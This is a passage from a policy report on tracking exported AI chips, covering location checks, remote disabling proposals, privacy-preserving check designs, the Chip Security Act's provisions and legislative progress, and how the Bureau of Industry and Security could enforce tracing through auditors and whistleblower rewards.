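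It is hard to say how much location checks contributed to this. Geopolitechs considers them a key reason for the summons. But American officials had also annoyed many people in China by publicly describing the H20 as a fourth-rate product whose sale would hold back Huawei. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign back doors and recommended Chinese chips for sensitive posts. Beijing had reasons to favour its own suppliers whatever Congress did, and the tracking proposal gave it a convenient argument for doing so.

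American agencies have added to the suspicion. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises a report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they were investigating. These trackers are separate from the chips, so a buyer could not find them by inspecting Nvidia's code.

### How other buyers might react

China's position is a poor guide to those of other buyers, because the controls exist to keep chips away from China. Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states and the European Union want American chips and can mostly get them, and none of them appears to have published a detailed position on location checks in chips. Their other actions suggest some willingness to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that Washington wanted his country to monitor every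 shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia introduced its export permit four months later. Singapore's review of its trade rules and the usage framework from G42 in the United Arab Emirates also suggest some willingness.

Private buyers may resent suspicion and delays more than they resent tracing software. Richard Rudometkin, the reseller who was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that the new US licence rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He is only one reseller, and he stands to gain more from a sale than his customers would lose from reduced secrecy.

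Transformer describes the opposite fear, that customers abroad will see the chips as tools of American surveillance and buy from Huawei instead. Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so few buyers could switch easily. Supporters of location checks expect them to increase exports, because the United States could safely sell more chips to countries it only partly trusts. So far, buyers in South-east Asia have benefited little. In November 2026 they got a stricter licence requirement and compulsory monitoring within two weeks of each other.

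### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Tracking and remote shutdown are different functions, although the Chinese regulator mentioned them together. A location check sends a result to a person, who decides what to do. Geofencing automatically restricts or disables a chip when it is outside an approved area. A kill switch lets someone disable the chip on command.

The difference between reporting and geofencing matters most when a measurement is wrong. Chips that are in Busan, as their owner declared, can fail a strict location test because messages to Seoul take a slow route. The owner would get an inquiry if the test only reports the failure, but geofencing would make the chips stop working.

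Some researchers have proposed mechanisms that would limit a chip's use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two from a January 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. One is offline licensing, which might work like this:

1. An authority signs a licence that lets one particular chip do a set amount of processing.
2. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
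3. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

A licence that let an H100 run for 30 days at full speed would cover about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. At 40% utilisation it would last 75 days. After that, a smuggled H100 would be useless without a new licence even if nobody knew where it was, which no location check can achieve. But if 7 million chips each needed a new licence every 75 days, an outage at the licensing authority would stop about 93,000 of them a day, giving attackers good reason to cause one. A thief who stole the signing key could also license every smuggled chip.

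RAND's other proposal is to limit which chips, or how many, a chip can communicate with. A smuggler could still use such a chip for small jobs but could not easily build a large training cluster by combining stolen lots. The Center for a New American Security also called for on-chip controls in January 2024. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, that proposal would require users to report processing data to manufacturers. These reports would disclose more than a location check does.

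Burga supports location verification but is wary of remote disabling. Whoever controls the disabling function might use it unilaterally, even when the location data are inconsistent. Requiring several parties to agree would reduce that danger, but an outsider might still find a way to disable the chips.

The two sides also disagree about whether the Chip Security Act could lead to a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" one, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. BIS could not use the bill to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one and a later Congress could still require it. The Center quotes a passage in the Senate version that would require the two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The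 passage does not mandate such modifications, but a foreign buyer could reasonably take note of it.

### Designs that disclose less

Several changes to the location check would reduce what it discloses, and most of them would make it somewhat easier to evade.

| Design | What it protects | Cost in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer per country | Exact timings and estimated position | Misses moves within the permitted area |
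| Landmarks run by several parties | The owner, against one dishonest operator | More false alarms if every landmark must agree |
| Check started by the owner | The data centre's closed network | The owner can pick a convenient moment |
| Check only at start-up | Daily patterns of use | A silent chip looks like one that has never restarted |
| Chips that check on their neighbours | The site's location | Misses a whole cluster that moves together |
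| Storage limits | Past movements | Less evidence for old cases |
| Independent code review | Customers, against undisclosed data collection | Little, if the check relies on signatures |

A landmark in Singapore could report only whether a GPU in Johor replied within 13.1 milliseconds, then delete the measured time. A reply within that limit rules out China, even over the fastest possible link. A thief who stole the results would learn hardly anything. But a GPU moved from Johor to Kuala Lumpur could also pass, which would matter if the licence named a particular site. Staff would also find it harder to explain a failed check without the measured time.

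Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a version in which the chip's own security processor would time authenticated messages to servers at known locations. The chip could then establish, for example, that it was in North America and not north-east Asia, and report only the region. Without authentication, an operator could mislead the chip with imitation servers nearby. The verifier would also have to trust the chip's clock, because a slow clock would make the messages' travel times seem shorter.

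Having several organisations run the landmarks protects an owner from a false accusation and the authority from a bribed operator. Suppose three organisations each run one landmark, and each landmark has an independent 1% chance of getting a slow answer from an honest GPU. If the GPU has to give all three a fast answer, about 3% of honest GPUs will fail. If two fast answers are enough, about 0.03% will fail, and one dishonest operator alone cannot clear a smuggled GPU. However, three organisations now have the server's internet address instead of one.

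A check can be just as accurate when the owner starts it. The data centre opens a connection to the landmark, which then sends a random number over that connection and times the reply. The firewall can keep blocking all incoming connections. To stop the owner from choosing when the check happens, the contract could require the data centre to keep the connection open so that the landmark can send a random number at any time.

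The strictest option in the Chip Security Act, as Newsroom America describes it, would have a GPU signal its location when it comes online. This timing makes sense because nobody can ship a GPU without unplugging it. An owner would disclose a few restarts a year instead of a daily record. But a smuggled GPU that never reconnects would look the same as a legitimate one that has run without interruption, so the authority would still need GPUs to check in occasionally.

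Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, has a technique in which neighbouring machines regularly contact each other to confirm that they are still together, without revealing where they are. It would detect someone removing two servers from a working data centre, but not a front company that sent its whole purchase to China and installed it there. One location check per site would cover much of that gap and disclose far less than a separate location record for every GPU.

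Storage limits work best if they differ for results and raw data. A verifier could delete timings and internet addresses after 90 days but keep the dated pass-or-fail results for the five years that export records must be kept. Fleet Intelligence does not seem to allow this, since Nvidia's *Settings* page describes a single retention period for a customer's data. The Gigabyte rack turned up in Shanghai about a year after the Malaysian shipment. By then, a 90-day limit would have erased the detailed measurements from when the rack probably moved, but the pass-or-fail record would still show when it stopped responding.

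Code review takes comparatively little work because the Fleet Intelligence agent's code is already public. Customers can also save a sample of its output to see exactly what it would send. A reviewer would have to repeat the work for each release and confirm that the program on the customer's machine came from the published code. The review would not cover what Nvidia's servers do with the data or how the GPU's firmware guards the device key. Those would need a separate inspection with Nvidia's consent.

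## Decide who must trace chips, and enforce it

US export law forbids diversion, but it does not generally require anyone to check where an AI chip is after delivery. Congress could require these checks by law for every exported chip of a certain class, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make them a condition of individual export licences. Sellers could also require them in their contracts. Alternatively, tracing could stay voluntary, with easier licensing for those who do it.

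### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Coverage | Speed | Incentive to report missing chips | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every exported chip in the class | Slow: Congress must act, then the agency writes rules | Strong only if silence is an offence that BIS is likely to discover | Fines, prosecution, loss of export privileges |
| Licence condition | Shipments that need a licence | Fast: BIS can start with the next licence | Weak: a report may endanger the next licence | The same penalties, and BIS can revoke the licence |
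| Seller's contract | The seller's own customers | Fastest | Weak: seller and customer both lose business | The seller may stop supplying, or may do nothing |
| Voluntary use | Companies that expect to pass | Fast, if BIS offers a good enough reward | Weak: a report may forfeit the reward | The company goes back to ordinary licensing |

BIS can set licence conditions without a new law, and it can use them more widely since its November 2026 rule extended licensing in South-east Asia. But American companies supplying their own data centres there are exempt from licensing, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to.

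Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds in the same week that Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026). A company can relax such terms as quickly as it introduced them, and it may lose a customer by enforcing them. Nvidia also cannot fine anyone who breaks its terms.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours voluntary checks, with streamlined access for companies that accept them and penalties for persistent offenders. The programme for approved data centres already worked roughly this way. Smugglers would not volunteer, but the scheme could help BIS find them by reducing the number of companies it has to check. Suppose 2 of 100 importers are smugglers and BIS can inspect 10. If it picks at random, it has a 19% chance of inspecting at least one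 smuggler. If 80 honest importers join the scheme and BIS picks its 10 from the remaining 20, the chance rises to 76%.

None of these routes makes a company want to report bad news. Suppose a server builder learns that a customer cannot account for $12 million worth of servers, the value of the shipment that Malaysian customs seized in October. Reporting this would lose the builder a customer worth, say, $5 million in profit. The export-control statute allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $24 million here. If the builder cares only about money and would not be fined for missing servers it reported, it should report them only if it sees more than a 21% chance (5 ÷ 24) of being caught and fined that much for hiding them. A legal duty to report therefore works only if someone can discover when a company has broken it.

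### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would write chip tracing into law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced Senate and House versions in May 2025. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed an updated text for the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

That text covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and closely related products, provided their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. The duty applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. The rules would therefore not cover a GPU that reached Malaysia before they took effect until someone reexported or transferred it, so most GPUs already abroad would be exempt at first.

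The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has gone to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The text lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps them under continuous, secure control, or from another organisation Commerce considers reliable;
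- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination, that Commerce finds gives "significant confidence".

The bill calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by a company and need no signature from a chip.

Commerce could set different requirements by region and by company, such as demanding timed checks from a Malaysian neocloud but accepting a declaration from Microsoft for a data centre in Germany. The law's strength would depend heavily on these choices, because an annual inventory announced a month ahead might meet the legal requirement but catch few smugglers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners might have time to prepare for an audit. The objection is fair, given what prosecutors say happened before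 the Super Micro inspection, but the wording does not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

The main requirement also concerns where a chip is, not who rents it, so it would not cover remote access.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be:

| Time after signing | Latest date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on feasible mechanisms and their costs |
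| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | Commerce issues final rules and requires the first mechanisms |
| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | Commerce completes its first study of improvements, which it then repeats annually for three years |
| Up to 2 years after that study | 31 December 2030 | Commerce may require improvements the study recommended |

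The first mechanisms must use techniques feasible when the law is enacted, which probably rules out GPU fingerprinting. Commerce also cannot use the bill to mandate location checks that need new hardware. For the A100, which has no suitable device key, Commerce would have to rely on audits or declarations.

Breaking the rules would count as violating the main export-control statute. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

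### How the bill changed

The bill became somewhat weaker between 2025 and June 2026. The table draws on Rehman's comparison, Huizenga's amendment and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft that shows the original wording beside proposed changes.

| Provision | May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
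| Standard | Location verification | Reliable checks for diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same checks, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support them |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information | Rules must require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion | Rules may require such a report |
| First study of improvements | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
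| Adopting improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The changes to the reporting duty matter most. The 2025 text required an exporter to act only on "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so an exporter that never checked might never have to act. The March text required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so an exporter could no longer ignore a chip that did not respond. The stricter duty would produce many false alarms, and exporters would have to investigate most cases before involving BIS.

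The June text kept this trigger but let Commerce leave out the duty. If Commerce did so, a neocloud could find that 500 of its GPUs had stopped responding and have no specific obligation under the new rules to tell BIS. Both 2026 versions also focus on diversion to restricted countries, whereas the 2025 duty covered a change of user anywhere.

The June text also narrows the later study, dropping the original questions about verifying workloads and modifying illicitly acquired chips. Its questions cover preventing tampering, the costs and new vulnerabilities each method might bring, and how much it would cost someone to defeat the method at scale. That last estimate would help show how far BIS could rely on device keys.

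Commerce's power to track chips hardly changed. The department "may" keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and may demand the information it needs from designers, sellers and distributors. This power would be the legal basis for a chip registry. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because a future AI treaty could also use it.

### Arguments for and against the bill

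The bill's sponsors present it as a way to keep exporting chips. Huizenga said it would scale up "best security practices", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which lets more chips leak. The June text partly reflects this argument by asking Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, but it does not promise looser rules to any country.

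The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, doubts that the tracking requirements are feasible. These companies would pay for the checks and might lose sales. Some supporters also have a commercial interest. GeoComply, which co-wrote a paper in favour of the bill, sells location checks.

CSIS, which does not sell chips, made more specific criticisms of the 2025 bill. It said that six months was far too short because major design changes take two to three years. Congress has since doubled the deadline and ruled out compulsory hardware changes for location checks. CSIS also said that no trusted network of landmark servers existed, but this is a less serious problem than it sounds, given the low cost estimates for landmarks and Nvidia's existing service. Finally, it said that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that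 doesn't respond might just be switched off. CSIS is right about this, which is a good reason to require a deadline for explaining unresponsive chips rather than to treat each one as stolen.

CSIS also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to review feasibility before Congress imposed any requirements. The bill's 210-day assessment would address some of the same questions, but Commerce would have to issue rules five months later even if it found difficulties, unless it used the waiver.

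### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, almost certainly by a recorded vote of 42–0. That count appears in the congressional record of actions, reproduced on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page, and in *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's own announcement gives no count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which may be because committees often vote by voice and then record the final vote later in the meeting.

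Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In July senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their version, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Jim Banks's office. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment. American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two allied groups pressed House leaders to keep all three bills. Semafor reported that the White House opposed them.

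Chip companies also lobbied. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD wanted the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions. It is hard to tell how much of this lobbying concerned tracking, because the AI Overwatch Act threatened their sales far more directly.

Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, endorsed the measures on 3 December, the day he questioned Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Chip Security Act was then close to becoming law but not yet in force. Negotiators may also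 have changed the June wording, and it would matter considerably whether the reporting duty says "shall" or "may".

### Whether BIS could enforce it

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, who would cost about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. The work includes writing the rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but the estimate does not list inspections of foreign data centres. It also gives little information about the cost to exporters, because the budget office does not count requirements for getting or keeping a licence as mandates on the private sector.

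BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to cover every kind of controlled export. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would still leave the agency short of the resources it needs, and they blame outdated technology as well as the small budget. The Chip Security Act would not provide the money, because Congress funds agencies through separate spending bills.

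Inspectors' salaries may be one of the smaller problems. If BIS visited 400 foreign data centres twice a year, and each visit took two inspectors three days including travel, the visits would take 4,800 working days a year, or about 22 full-time inspectors. At the budget office's figure, they would cost $5.3 million a year, a little over 1% of the requested budget.

Getting staff to the right places is harder. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and they dealt with all controlled goods. The host government must consent to any new post. CSIS wants more attachés in countries that smugglers route goods through, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, along with data-sharing agreements and better software for analysing supply chains. BIS also needs a system that can match a licence, a sales record and a failed location check for the same chip. Without one,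 the new reports would mostly add to a backlog. According to CAIS Action Fund, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has said that the smuggling the agency catches may be only a small part of the total.

### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors could do some of this work, though no system for accrediting them exists yet. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would set standards and accredit firms to inspect data centres, trace sales documents and review customer checks. BIS itself would investigate the suspicious cases. A firm with an office in Kuala Lumpur could start sooner than a new American attaché.

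If a neocloud hires its own auditor, the auditor may feel pressure to overlook missing GPUs, because reporting them could lose it next year's contract. BIS could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a pool that all exporters fund, and repeating some of their inspections. If BIS rechecked 10% of audits at random and an auditor falsified ten reports, there would be a 65% chance that BIS rechecked at least one of them.

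A randomised trial by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues provides good evidence that such measures work. They ran it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

The auditors in the trial had reason to lie, but replicas can also fool an honest auditor, as prosecutors say happened at Super Micro. Accreditation would therefore have to require auditors to test the hardware as well as check the labels.

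### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a diversion that every formal check has missed, because setting out thousands of dummy servers and repacking the real ones takes many people. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The bill is not among the three chip bills that The Business Times lists in the defence package.

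The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. On those terms, a $24 million fine for a $12 million shipment would earn an informant between $2.4 million and $7.2 million. A smuggler would probably pay a warehouse worker in Malaysia far less than that to stay silent.

Rewards could also push the server builder to report its customer's missing servers when it would rather keep quiet. If 20 people know about the loss and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Once that chance reaches 21%, it is cheaper for the builder to report the loss itself than to stay quiet.

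Rewards paid as a share of fines would work less well against shell companies. A front in Hong Kong with no assets may never pay its fine, so informants would have little reason to take the risk. BIS could instead pay them from a central fund or give them a share of the value of any servers it recovers. Informants abroad would also need protection that US law cannot easily provide, particularly in China, where the authorities could treat reporting a smuggler to an American agency as a crime.
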